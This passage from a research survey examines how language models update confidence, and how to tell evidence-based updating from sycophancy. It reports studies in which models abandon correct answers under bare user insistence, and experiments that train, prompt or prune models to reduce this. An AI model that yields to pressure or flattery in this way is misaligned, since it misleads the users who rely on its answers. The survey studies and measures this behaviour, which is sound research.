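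They tried the corrections on 300 simulated searches by a perfectly rational agent, adding as much noise as they had estimated in the models' readings. Before correction, the score was −0.035 and the excess movement was 0.024, so the agent would have wrongly appeared to over-update on both tests. The corrected values were 0.002 and −0.001, and neither differed significantly from zero.

Even with the corrections, the language models showed excess movement and negative scores in every round. Their confidence moved about three times as much after the first results as later. The correction for movement is, if anything, too strong for a model that over-updates. Such a model's confidence also goes up and then down, so the correction removes some of the real effect along with the noise.

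Both corrections assume that errors in different rounds are unrelated, which would be false if a judge misread a model's style in the same way every time. Confidence is also hard to infer from choices, because a good experimenter may move on from an option just to learn about others.

An overconfident prior could also produce these results, just as an underconfident one could produce the opposite results in the reasoning study. If a model is 90 percent sure of a ligand when only 50 percent is justified, the measurements will usually, and correctly, lower its confidence. This may account for some of the large first update. But the researchers also ran a version that removed the chemistry and gave the options unrelated names such as "Lamborghini" and "birch". The models still over-updated, even though they had no relevant knowledge to be overconfident about.

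Confidence drifted outwards in the first study and fell back in the second, but the results don't contradict each other, because the first study gave models time to think and the second gave them data. Akke and colleagues suggest that models become entrenched when they get no new data and overreact when they do. No experiment has yet tested this by giving the same models the same questions with and without new evidence and measuring their confidence the same way each time.

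### Evidence that the model writes itself

Conservation weights each possible posterior by the model's own probability of reaching it, but experimenters usually choose the evidence themselves. Letting the model generate the evidence avoids this problem. If a model gives heads a probability of 0.6 on the next toss and then writes that toss, it will write heads 60 percent of the time. To be coherent, its predictions for the following toss must then average 0.6. They could be 0.66 after heads and 0.51 after tails, for instance, but not 0.66 and 0.60, which average 0.636.

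*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applies this idea to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without further training. Its example is a drug trial with 100 patients, of whom 50 have reported results. A model that makes up results for the other 50 learns nothing new about the drug, so its prediction for patient 51 should be the same, on average, before and after it invents results for the other patients. The paper calls a systematic change an "introspective hallucination", because the prediction has changed without any new evidence.

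Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple artificial data. The models satisfied the rule over short runs of generated data, but their predictions drifted over longer ones. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions and found the opposite timing. They told Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same question repeatedly in one continuous text, and recorded its token probabilities before each new answer. On common-sense questions, the average probabilities drifted for roughly the first five answers and then settled. The studies differ too much in their tasks and models to tell which difference reversed the pattern.

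Two methods reduced the drift. The first asked the model the question five separate times beforehand and put those answers in the prompt. The second trained the model further, with a penalty for gaps between its earlier and later predictions. The training worked on both Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and combining the two methods worked best.

A model can pass this test and still treat its own output as evidence. Suppose an observer follows the coin formula, (k + 1)/(n + 2), but generates each toss at random from its own prediction. It starts at 1/2 and moves to 2/3 if it generates heads or 1/3 if it generates tails, which average 1/2. If it continues, its confidence will settle at some value between 0 and 1 that depends only on its own random choices. It obeys conservation at every step, but it forms a firm estimate of the coin's bias without seeing any real tosses.

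A coherent model also doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated. When Kim, Lee and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B without the prepared answers, the probabilities it eventually settled on gave the right answer to only 50 percent of the common-sense questions, compared with 78 percent when they asked each question once in the normal way. Adding five prepared answers brought accuracy back to 78 percent and reduced the drift, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.127 to 0.197.

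## Comparing evidence with bare social pressure

When a model changes its answer after a user objects, there are at least three possible explanations, and the changed answer looks the same under each. The model may have checked its work and found a mistake, which is updating. It may have adopted the user's view although the objection contained no evidence, which is capitulation. Or its answers may vary so much that it would have changed this one if simply asked again.

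Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge an update by the support available when the model answered rather than by whether the new answer is correct, because a model can give in to a user who happens to be right, and good evidence sometimes points to a false answer.

### The paired design

Researchers can separate updating on evidence from giving in to pressure by testing a model on the same question and proposed answer in two versions. In one, the user gives a reason for the answer, and in the other, the user only insists on it. The proposed answer is equally plausible in both and the model's prior is equally strong, so any difference in the model's response comes from the reason. A control version, which asks the model to answer again without any objection, shows how often it would have changed its answer anyway.

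The design needs questions that the model first got right and questions that it got wrong:

| | User only insists | User gives a good reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model was right, user proposes a wrong answer | A change is usually capitulation | A change may be reasonable, though it does harm |
| Model was wrong, user proposes the right answer | A change is lucky capitulation or self-correction | A change is what the evidence calls for |

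As with the selectivity scores of Nee and colleagues, the results for right and wrong first answers mean little without each other.

The reasons given to the model must be real evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) takes them word for word from Wikipedia. *SWAY* (2026) uses 100 questions, such as whether the United States should continue fracking. It combines evidence for and against with 24 phrasings of the question that presuppose an answer.

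Adding a reason also makes the message longer, which can matter by itself. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested whether including a written rationale in the model's own earlier turn made it less likely to change its answer. Filler of the same length, which claimed careful thought but gave no argument, had much of the same effect. The test varied the model's text, not the user's, but it suggests padding the insistence-only message to the length of the one with a reason.

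A model can give a correct first answer to a question it usually gets wrong. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) sorts puzzles by whether the model usually solved them, and reports results for conversations in which the model had just answered correctly. With reasoning switched off, models then adopted the user's answer in 3.0 percent of these conversations for puzzles they usually solved, and in 38.6 percent for puzzles they usually failed. Bayes' rule predicts a difference in this direction, because an answer the model reaches only occasionally has a weak prior. Researchers therefore need to ask each question several times before applying any pressure.

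### How often insistence alone changes an answer

Several studies measure the effect of insistence alone. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fabricated. When the user then wrote "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer", the models changed 4 to 11 percent of their answers. When the user said that the model was wrong and named the opposite verdict, they changed 15.5 to 34 percent.

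Jittham describes the contradiction as false pressure, but the user always took the opposite side, and so was right whenever the model had been wrong. Changes from a right answer to a wrong one made up 13 to 27.5 percent of all trials. OpenAI's o3 was initially right in 73.5 percent of trials and wrong in 26.5 percent. It changed from right to wrong in 18.0 percent of trials and from wrong to right in 6.5 percent, so it abandoned about 24.5 percent of its right answers and the same share of its wrong ones. Changes from right to wrong were more common because o3 had more right answers to give up, not because it gave them up more readily.

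The other five models abandoned right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, but the reported figures are not fully consistent. On average, the answer changes should have lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points, but reported accuracy fell by only 6.3. The task was also close to guesswork, with initial accuracy between 51.5 and 73.5 percent. A model that is 55 percent confident loses little accuracy by deferring to almost anyone, so models may abandon their answers much less often on questions they can answer reliably. All six models are from 2025 or earlier.

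*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) applied the same pushback to right and wrong answers. The two models switched from right answers to wrong ones 41.8 and 43.1 percent of the time, but from wrong answers to right ones only 12.5 and 14.0 percent of the time. The pushback did more harm than good, but as with Nee and colleagues' selectivity score, it is easier to lose a right answer than to reach one, and a model that started out wrong may not know the right answer.

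Scoring also affects these rates. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) uses a judging model to record each reply's final answer and to separate wrong answers from replies that retract an answer without offering another. Apologies can make a reply sound like a surrender even when it ends with the original answer. The judge gave correct answers too little credit, so the paper's capitulation rates are, if anything, too high.

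The form of the pressure affects how often models adopt a wrong answer. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, gave five multimodal models, which take images as well as text, questions about clocks, pathology images, mathematical figures and social stereotypes. They kept the questions that each model answered correctly and then proposed a wrong answer in one of five ways. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer, averaged over the five models.

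| How the user presents the wrong answer | Within the question (%) | After the model has answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 57.9 | 51.7 |
| Appeal to authority | 45.1 | 34.8 |
| Appeal to social consensus | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| User's belief | 30.2 | 32.6 |
| User's firm conviction | 24.0 | 23.8 |

The plain statement was the most effective form, and expressing strong conviction was the least. One explanation is that "I'm convinced" marks a claim as an opinion, while a plain statement presents it as a fact. This fits Jhang's experiment, in which models discounted a sentence introduced as hearsay. It is also a more natural explanation than a desire to please, which one would expect to make models yield most to the user who cares most about the answer. But Islam and colleagues found that the order of the less effective forms changed when they reworded the prompts, so the only reliable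 result is that the plain statement was the most effective.

Some models did better when the pressure came after their first answer, and others did worse. Grok 4.2's average rate fell from 36.9 to 10.8 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 40.1 to 51.2 percent. The test used only questions the models had first answered correctly, so these rates don't measure whether a model would have accepted a good correction.

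### Different behaviour behind the same change

Huang and Zhang tested eleven proprietary models with a control that most studies lack. They replayed each conversation twice, once with the user's line of pushback and once with only that line deleted. The effect of the pushback is the difference in how often the model changed its answer between the two versions. On the longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed as many as 26 percent of its answers even without the pushback, and an ordinary capitulation rate would have included all of those changes.

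One part of the study used 240 short moral stories, including one in which the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 called this acceptable in all 21 earlier answers and again in the control, but called it wrong when the user added a fairly confident opinion that it was wrong.

An opposing opinion and a mild challenge that named no alternative had very different effects. The table gives the increase in changed verdicts over the control, in percentage points.

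| Model | Opposing opinion | Mild challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten models, sycophancy rankings when the pushback was an opinion were almost unrelated to rankings when it was a challenge, with an average correlation of −0.01. Whether Claude Haiku 4.5 counts as more sycophantic than GPT-5 mini therefore depends on which kind of pushback the experimenter used.

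Both kinds had much more effect where a model's own verdicts had been split. For opposing opinions, the increase was 39.7 points larger on those stories than on stories where all 21 verdicts agreed. A model should change its verdict more often when it is less certain, but Claude Sonnet 5 changed 17.5 points more often than in the control even where its verdicts had been unanimous. Twenty-one identical verdicts are consistent with a confidence as low as about 0.87, but even then, changing sides would be justified only if the user were right more than 87 percent of the time.

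On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed new calculations in 15 percent of its control replies, but in 70 to 91 percent of its replies to four of the six polite forms of pushback. Between 85 and 94 percent of the recalculated replies ended on the correct side. When the pushback was a fairly confident opinion, the model abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51.1 points.

Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work. Of its replies under pressure that showed no calculation, 98 percent switched answers. When the user stated the same opinion, it abandoned right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. The user's line gave neither model any evidence about the sum, but Sonnet responded by checking its answer, and the check produced the evidence. A high rate of change after "Are you sure?" is therefore not a fault in itself if the model has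 reworked the problem.

### Deference as a slope

Outside multiple-choice tests, a model more often softens its view than reverses it. The Pander Score is a measure of such partial shifts. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, wrote up to 32 prompts for each of 349 claims, with the user sounding anywhere from sceptical to convinced. Two judging models then estimated how much confidence the user's prompt and the model's reply each expressed. For each claim, the researchers fitted

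log odds in the reply = α + β × log odds in the user's prompt

They averaged β over the claims and multiplied it by 100. A score of 0 means the user's attitude makes no difference. With a score of 28, a model that would otherwise express 50 percent confidence would express about 40 percent to a user who sounds 20 percent confident, and about 60 percent to one who sounds 80 percent confident.

In August 2026, the scores of eight companies' main models ranged from 1 (not distinguishable from zero) for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 16. Scores rose sharply when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, such as writing a report based on it, reaching 19 for Claude Fable 5, 65 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 70 for GLM-5.2. Botas and colleagues included only tasks where an accurate answer clearly mattered,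 so that models would not be penalized for tasks like writing one side of a school debate.

Scores depend on which model writes the prompts. Every model scored 8 to 22 points higher in conversation on prompts written by GPT-5.4 mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash, although the ranking hardly changed. The researchers removed any prompt that seemed to contain new evidence, so the score covers only the insistence half of the paired design. They acknowledge that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs would also score well.

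### BASIL: the user's opinion against a stranger's

BASIL, which appeared at the 2026 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, measures both how far an opinion moves a model and whether the movement makes its probabilities less coherent. Of the five probabilities that Atwell and colleagues elicit, the prior for an outcome X and the two likelihoods of the evidence E imply a posterior:

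P\*(X | E) = P(E | X) × P(X) / [P(E | X) × P(X) + P(E | not X) × (1 − P(X))]

The denominator is the probability of E, so the researchers calculate it from the other answers instead of using the figure the model gave directly.

They then ask for the posterior with three prompts. In the neutral prompt, they tell the model to suppose that E is known. In the stranger's prompt, a named person believes X because of E. The user's prompt replaces the name with "I".

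Suppose the prior is 0.5 and the two likelihoods are 0.6 and 0.2, so the implied posterior is 0.75. The model answers 0.70 to the neutral prompt, 0.74 when the prompt includes a stranger's opinion and 0.82 when it includes the user's. The descriptive measure is the change in log odds, which is 0.20 from neutral to stranger and 0.47 from stranger to user. The normative measure is the change in error, where error is the distance from the implied posterior. Over many cases, the researchers take the root mean square of the errors. Here the error falls from 0.05 to 0.01 with the stranger's opinion and rises to 0.07 with the user's.

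They applied this to three tasks without certain answers:

- **Conversations.** The model reads part of a negotiation or argument and predicts how it will end. GPT-5.1 wrote the evidence, such as a scenario in which both sides are willing to compromise.
- **Moral judgments.** The model judges whether an action is moral, and the evidence is an extra circumstance, also written by GPT-5.1.
- **Cultural norms.** The model judges whether behaviour is socially acceptable, and the evidence is the country where it takes place.

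Two human annotators checked 100 examples of the written evidence. On average they approved 92 percent of the examples for the moral task and 77 percent for the conversations. The table shows the results when the models stated a probability once, with randomness switched off.

| Model | Error with neutral prompt | Shift for a stranger's opinion (log odds) | Extra shift for the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
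| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.307 | −0.042 | 1.163 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.293 | −0.079 | 0.624 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.454 | 0.264 | 0.351 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.257 | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.197 | 0.323 | 0.075 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.269 | 0.083 | 0.069 |

The extra shift for the user was statistically significant in every model, but its size varied widely. It would move a confidence of 0.50 to 0.76 in Llama 3.2 1B, but only to 0.52 in Claude Haiku 4.5. When the researchers asked five times with randomness on, Llama 3.2 1B's extra shift fell to 0.350, so much of the largest effect depends on how they measured confidence.

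The shift for a stranger's opinion is harder to interpret than the extra shift for the user's, because the neutral prompt presents E as known, while the other two mention E only as somebody's reason. A model that doubts the reason should change its confidence less, which may explain why a stranger's support seemed to have no effect on the two Llama models.

### Why deference does more harm in a model that over-updates

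Replacing the neutral prompt with one that included the user's opinion changed overall error only slightly, by between −0.032 and +0.059. These averages are small because large changes in opposite directions offset each other. Deference can cancel a model's under-updating, the "right-for-the-wrong-reason" pattern, but it makes over-updating worse. Suppose the evidence justifies a posterior of 0.857 and the model's is 0.92. If the user's opinion adds 0.5 to the model's log odds, its posterior rises to 0.95 and its error grows from 0.063 to 0.093.

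Atwell and colleagues split their cases in this way. Where the model had over-updated and then moved further towards the user's view, the error rose by 0.032 to 0.213, depending on the model. Where it had under-updated, the error fell by 0.087 to 0.355. The error had to rise in the first group, because an estimate already above the target gets further from it by moving up, so only the size of the rise is an empirical result. The error did not have to fall in the second group, because a strong enough push could have carried the model well past the target. The fall is also a poor reason to welcome deference, since the model would move just as far towards a mistaken user.

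The errors under the neutral prompt are larger than any average increase from the user's opinion. The likelihood questions may cause some of these errors. For example, a model has to state how probable it is that some acceptable behaviour takes place in a particular country. The answer might be well below 1 percent, and rounding two such numbers can greatly change their ratio. The implied posterior was exactly 0 or 1 in 16.7 percent of cases and undefined in another 6.3 percent.

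### Calibration and fine-tuning in BASIL

The researchers tried to reduce these errors in two ways. Their calibration method uses known outcomes to correct the model's priors, and then adjusts each posterior to match:

new posterior odds = old posterior odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

Correcting the priors alone increased the Bayesian error, while correcting both reduced it significantly. The method doesn't change how the model updates. It adds the same amount to the log odds of the stated and implied posteriors, so the gap between them in log odds stays the same. The improvement must therefore come from where the probabilities fall on the 0-to-1 scale. One likely contribution is that the share of implied posteriors at exactly 0 or 1 fell from 16.7 to 4.9 percent. The extra shift for the user's opinion barely changed, as expected.

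Two fine-tuning methods significantly reduced the Bayesian error of Llama 3.2 1B. For BayesSFT, the researchers trained the model on 600 of its own most coherent posteriors, with the same target whether the prompt was neutral, a stranger's or the user's. For BayesDPO, they trained it to prefer the more coherent posterior in each pair. The extra shift for the user fell from 1.163 to 0.120 with BayesSFT and to 0.408 with BayesDPO.

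BayesSFT raised the shift for a stranger's opinion from −0.042 to 0.657. The model had largely stopped favouring the user over other people, but it still shifted a lot when anyone gave an opinion. With five samples, the total shift from neutral to user rose from 0.505 to 0.774 under BayesSFT and fell to 0.344 under BayesDPO. These results come from a single very small model.

### The same false claim from different sources

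Finding that users influence a model more than strangers do doesn't show whether users also influence it more than sources that deserve to. Shapira and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took hard multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly and added a sentence supporting the wrong option that another model had rated most plausible.

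The sentence said that the user believed the answer, that a neutral third party such as a friend had given it, or that it came from a credible source, such as a professor, a textbook or several independent experts. The models followed the user more often than the neutral third party, as in BASIL, but they followed the credible sources much more often than either.

When the prompt said how often the source had been right, the models followed a 50 percent accurate source more often than a 20 percent one, and a 90 percent accurate source more often still. That order is correct, but how much weight each source deserves is harder to determine, because it depends on how the source's mistakes are distributed. These questions usually have ten options. If a source spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong options, its support for an option has a likelihood ratio of 2.25 over any other option at 20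 percent accuracy, 9 at 50 percent and 81 at 90 percent. But the researchers had the source support the most tempting wrong answer. If half of a source's mistakes fall on that answer, the ratios in its favour over the right answer are only 0.5, 2 and 18. The 20 percent source's support for the wrong answer is then slight evidence for the right one.

In another test, a user and a credible source supported different wrong options in the same prompt. When the models abandoned their own answer, they chose the source's option more often than the user's, frequently by a large margin. The researchers swapped the options between the user and the source and varied the order of the statements, so neither the choice of options nor their order can explain the result. This suggests that models don't simply agree with the user.

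A model can also resist users without being any better at weighing evidence. Shapira and colleagues compared how models respond to suggestions from users and from credible sources, using questions half of which the model had first answered wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78 percent of the time and the credible source's 98 percent of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21 and 27 percent. Opus was much harder for users to mislead, but it also rejected most suggestions from textbooks and experts, including correct ones. It may have been surer of its first answers, and counting changed answers can't rule that out. When the researchers suppressed deference to users by altering prompts or the models themselves, the models also became less responsive to credible sources.

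### Whether it matters who sees the answer

The user is both a source of claims and the audience for the reply. A model might internally rate the right answer highest and still give the user's answer because the user will read it. To test for this, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both cases, they said the score depended only on factual correctness.

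The user's false claim shifted the models' answers by about the same amount whether or not the user would receive the reply. Models that ignored the instructions would have produced the same result, so the researchers checked that the models understood who would receive the reply. To test whether the models could act on that information, the researchers also gave them a separate choice between an option that earned points only if the user received the reply and one that earned a fixed number of points regardless.

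This is good evidence against the explanation that the model tailors its answer to whoever is watching, but weaker evidence about the origin of the behaviour. Human raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, and training on their ratings could have produced a general habit of following users' suggestions. That habit could persist even when a prompt says that the user has left the room. Telling the models in both conditions that only correctness counted may also have removed some of the difference the test was meant to detect.

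### How much a user's opinion should count

People's opinions are evidence, since people believe true things somewhat more often than false ones, but many sycophancy tests treat any movement towards the user as a fault. Suppose 60 percent of users accept a claim when it is true and 40 percent when it is false. The model's log odds should then be 2 × ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.81, higher when a user accepts the claim than when a user rejects it. If users who accept the claim sound 80 percent confident in it and those who reject it sound 20 percent confident, their confidence levels are 2.77 apart in log odds, so the rational slope is 0.81/2.77, or 0.29. That is a Pander Score of 29, one point higher than the most deferential model's score in conversation.

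Botas and colleagues have a partial answer, because they chose claims about which ordinary users are unlikely to know anything the model doesn't. If a user has read the same articles that are in the model's training data, their opinion mostly repeats evidence the model already has, and the right score is close to zero. The right score would be much higher for a user describing their own symptoms or a machine they are standing next to.

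A better standard is how far the model would move if an equally reliable stranger gave the same opinion. If the user and the stranger have the same track record and access to the facts, their opinions have the same likelihood ratio, and any extra movement toward the user's opinion is sycophancy. BASIL and the source experiment both approximate this comparison, but neither states how reliable the user is. Shapira and colleagues gave accuracy figures only for an independent source. Their stranger's opinion also reached the model through the user, which could justify a slightly smaller update. An experiment that stated the same accuracy for the user and the stranger would be a cleaner test.

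A model that treats a user's opinion and a stranger's equally can still overreact to both. Kumaran and colleagues found large overreactions to an adviser who was not the user. A full test therefore needs to compare the user with a stranger, to isolate the effect of who is speaking, and to use opinions of known accuracy, to establish how far either should move the model.

Repeated insistence should add very little. Once a user has made a claim, the evidence in a repetition is

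likelihood ratio = P(user repeats the claim, if it is true) / P(user repeats the claim, if it is false)

Most people who disagree with a model will repeat themselves whether they are right or wrong, so this ratio is close to 1. It may be slightly higher, because some people who are wrong will check and back down. Suppose the model is 0.90 confident in its answer to a two-way question, and the user prefers the other answer. If the user is right on 70 percent of such questions, the model's confidence should fall to 0.79 when the user first disagrees. If 90 percent of users who are right persist when challenged, compared with 70 percent of those who are wrong, a repetition should lower it only to 0.75. A model that treated every repetition as an independent opinion would fall to 0.41 after the third statement and switch to the user's answer, even though the user had given no reasons.

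## Changing the model to see whether yielding and updating come apart

A model that gives in to insistent users and also accepts good corrections might do both for the same reason. Observing its answers can't show whether it does, but changing the model can help. If researchers train a model to resist insistence and it also becomes less responsive to evidence, then either the two responses share a cause inside the network or the training didn't require the model to distinguish insistence from evidence. If the model yields less but still responds to evidence, the two responses are separable, at least in that model.

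### Training a model to resist pressure

In August 2026, Ma, Zou and colleagues tried this on four small open models in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They used four conditions:

- **Baseline.** The model answers a question and receives no second message.
- **Pressure.** The user says they think a particular wrong answer is right, and asks if the model is sure.
- **Evidence.** The second message is a reference note that supports the right answer.
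- **User evidence.** The second message has the same note, but opens with "I think".

The yielding rate is the share of right first answers that the model changes to wrong ones under pressure. The updating rate is the share of wrong first answers that it corrects after the note. The questions covered common misconceptions, little-known people and places, true-or-false claims, and algebra problems. The note for an algebra problem was a worked solution, but the note for a misconception could be much less direct. For example, one question asked for the smallest country of at least one square mile, and the note gave the areas of Nauru (8.1 square miles) and Monaco (0.80), so the model had to work out that the answer was Nauru.

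The table shows the average rates before any training.

| Model | Yielding (%) | Updating on the note (%) | Updating on the user's version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

All four models updated less when the user stated the evidence. A tendency to please the user would have made them update more, so the words "I think" probably made the note sound less reliable, much as "someone said" did in Jhang's experiment.

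Ma and colleagues then trained the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to make the preferred reply in each pair more probable. In one set of pairs, the preferred reply kept a right answer under pressure. In another, it corrected a wrong answer after evidence. A joint set combined the two. The table shows how training on two of these sets changed Llama-3.1-8B's rates. Each cell lists the percentage-point changes in yielding, updating on the note, and updating on the user's version, in that order.

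| Questions | Pressure pairs only | Joint pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | −26.6 / +0.1 / −3.0 | −20.8 / +11.9 / +11.9 |
| Little-known people and places | −41.9 / +9.6 / +11.3 | −46.9 / +13.5 / +20.1 |
| True-or-false claims | −32.9 / −53.7 / −48.9 | −26.4 / +0.9 / +9.7 |
| Algebra | −25.9 / −18.3 / −53.2 | +11.1 / +7.3 / −0.2 |

Training on pressure alone reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In 9 of those 12, at least one updating rate fell. The researchers counted these as trade-offs, but they included any fall, however small, so the count is weak evidence by itself. If training had no effect on updating, and each of the two rates was equally likely to rise or fall independently of the other, at least one would fall in about 9 of 12 combinations. The 3.0-point fall on misconceptions amounts to about two questions.

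The largest losses are far too big to be chance, but they may partly reflect a drop in indiscriminate switching rather than in good judgment. On the true-or-false claims, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 91.2 percent of its right answers under pressure and corrected 79.9 percent of its wrong ones after the note. Only two answers were possible, so a model that always reversed itself after the second message would score 100 percent on both. The study didn't test how often the model reversed itself after a neutral second message. Some of the 53.7 points it lost may therefore have come from switching that happened to land on the right answer.

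The pressure pairs also contained no case in which a second message justified a new answer, so a model could fit them perfectly by learning never to change its answer. That strategy would not fit the joint pairs. With those, yielding fell while both updating rates rose in 9 of the 16 combinations, so training separated the two behaviours in at least these cases. The models may have learned to recognize a reference note by its form. The user's version partly tests this, since it opens with "I think" just as the pressure message does. A better test would add notes that look the same but contain irrelevant or false information.

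Qwen3-8B, which yielded least before training, was the exception. Training on the pressure pairs made it yield more on all four question sets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points, and joint training produced trade-offs on three of the four. The researchers found a similar pattern when they trained the models simply to imitate the preferred replies. Trade-offs appeared in 9 of the 13 cases where pressure training worked and in 6 of the 16 joint cases.

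### Shared neurons

Ma and colleagues also looked for a shared cause inside the networks. For both yielding and updating, they ranked neurons by estimated effect on the model's preference between the right and wrong answers. On the misconception questions, 32 to 45 of the top 50 neurons for yielding were also in the top 50 for updating, depending on the model. Two random sets of 50 would almost never overlap. The average change in the model's activations after pressure was also similar in direction to the average change after evidence, with a cosine between 0.40 and 0.84 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions).

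These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers measured both changes from a baseline with no second message. Neurons that respond to any second message, or that turn a preference into an answer, would therefore appear on both lists. A baseline with an irrelevant second message would have shown how much of the overlap is specific to changing an answer.

They then removed the shared part of the two directions and steered the models with what remained. Of the 36 settings, 10 now improved both updating rates without increasing yielding, up from 5. The gains were small. In the best setting for Gemma-3-4B, which left the shared part in, yielding fell by 10.3 points, or about four questions.

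### Changing one model at a time

In Shapira and colleagues' comparison of frontier models, Claude Opus 5 followed both users and credible sources far less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did. This looks like the same trade-off, but greater confidence in its first answers could produce the pattern by itself. Suppose two models both give a user's disagreement a likelihood ratio of 2 and a textbook's a ratio of 9. On a two-way question, a model with a confidence of 0.6 has odds of 1.5 for its answer, so either source will change its answer, while a model with a confidence of 0.95 has odds of 19, so neither will. The second model looks both less sycophantic and less open to evidence, although the two weigh evidence identically.

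To avoid this problem, Shapira and colleagues also compared each model with a modified version of itself. They added one of two system prompts, which are standing instructions a model receives before the conversation. The milder prompt told the model to check a user's claim before agreeing with it. The firmer one told it to treat such claims as hypotheses and not to change an answer just because the user pushed back. They also tried steering on two open models.

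Neither prompt mentioned outside sources, yet models that became less likely to follow users also tended to become less likely to follow credible sources. The two reductions correlated at 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open ones. Differences in starting confidence between models can't explain this, since each comparison involves only one model. But the correlations were probably calculated from few data points, because there were only four frontier models and two prompts.

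The reduction could also have come from the model following its instruction to be suspicious of what users claim, rather than from any shared mechanism. In most versions of the test, the user's message reported the source's claim, as in "A professor who teaches this subject says the answer is B". A model with that instruction could reasonably doubt that the professor had said so.

### Removing a thousand weights

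Pruning, which means setting some of a network's weights to zero, gives the model no instruction to interpret. Shapira and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and chose the weights using 512 examples per model in which it had given in to a user. Each weight w received a score:

score(w) = average of −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

Here ℓ is the negative log probability of the sycophantic reply, and ∂ℓ/∂w is how fast ℓ changes as the weight w increases. Setting w to zero changes it by −w, so multiplying −w by ∂ℓ/∂w estimates how much ℓ will rise. A high score means removing the weight should make the sycophantic reply less likely.

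The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions. Of the remaining weights, they set the 1,000 with the highest scores to zero, about one in ten million of those they could have chosen. None of the examples they used to choose them contained a credible source or a correct suggestion.

On new questions with familiar wording, pruning cut the rate at which Llama yielded to users from 57.4 to 37.5 percent, and Qwen's from 51.3 to 29.4 percent. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network had almost no effect. Accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam barely changed for Llama (57.0 to 57.7 percent) but fell for Qwen (67.9 to 64.3 percent). The milder system prompt cut Llama's yielding further, to 21.8 percent, but its exam accuracy fell to 35.9 percent.

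The model's response to credible sources also weakened. The table shows how far a claim moved the log odds of the answer it supported, before and after pruning.

| Claim | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| User supports a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Reliable source supports a wrong answer | 6.49 → 3.88 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
| User supports the right answer | 5.91 → 2.95 | 19.06 → 13.29 |
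| Reliable source supports the right answer | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

This is better evidence of a shared cause than the comparison of Opus with Sonnet or the prompt experiments. Each model was compared with its own unpruned version, there was no instruction about users that it could have applied to sources too, and pruning did limited damage to other abilities. In Llama, pruning cut the useful response to a source's correct claim by 53 percent and the harmful response to a user's wrong claim by 35 percent. In Qwen, the cuts were 25 and 42 percent, respectively.

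Even so, the shared cause may be copying rather than weighing evidence. The claims in the table all name an option, and the model must answer with an option's letter, so the weights might just help it repeat what it has read. Shapira and colleagues also tested claims that an answer was wrong, with no alternative named. Pruning reduced Llama's response to these by only 11 to 17 percent, as expected if the weights mainly helped it copy a named option. It reduced Qwen's by 34 to 41 percent, about as much as for the other claims, so copying is a poor explanation for Qwen's results.

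A weaker response to a source can also be a better one. Some sources had a stated accuracy of 90 percent. If such a source's errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, its support for an answer has a likelihood ratio of 27 on a four-option question and 36 on a five-option one, or 3.3 to 3.6 in log odds. Llama moved by more than 6 before pruning, which is far too much, and by 2.9 to 3.9 afterwards, which is close to correct. This comparison is approximate because the averages include professors and textbooks with no stated accuracy. Simply counting changed answers would classify the smaller movement as lost updating, when it may be an improvement.

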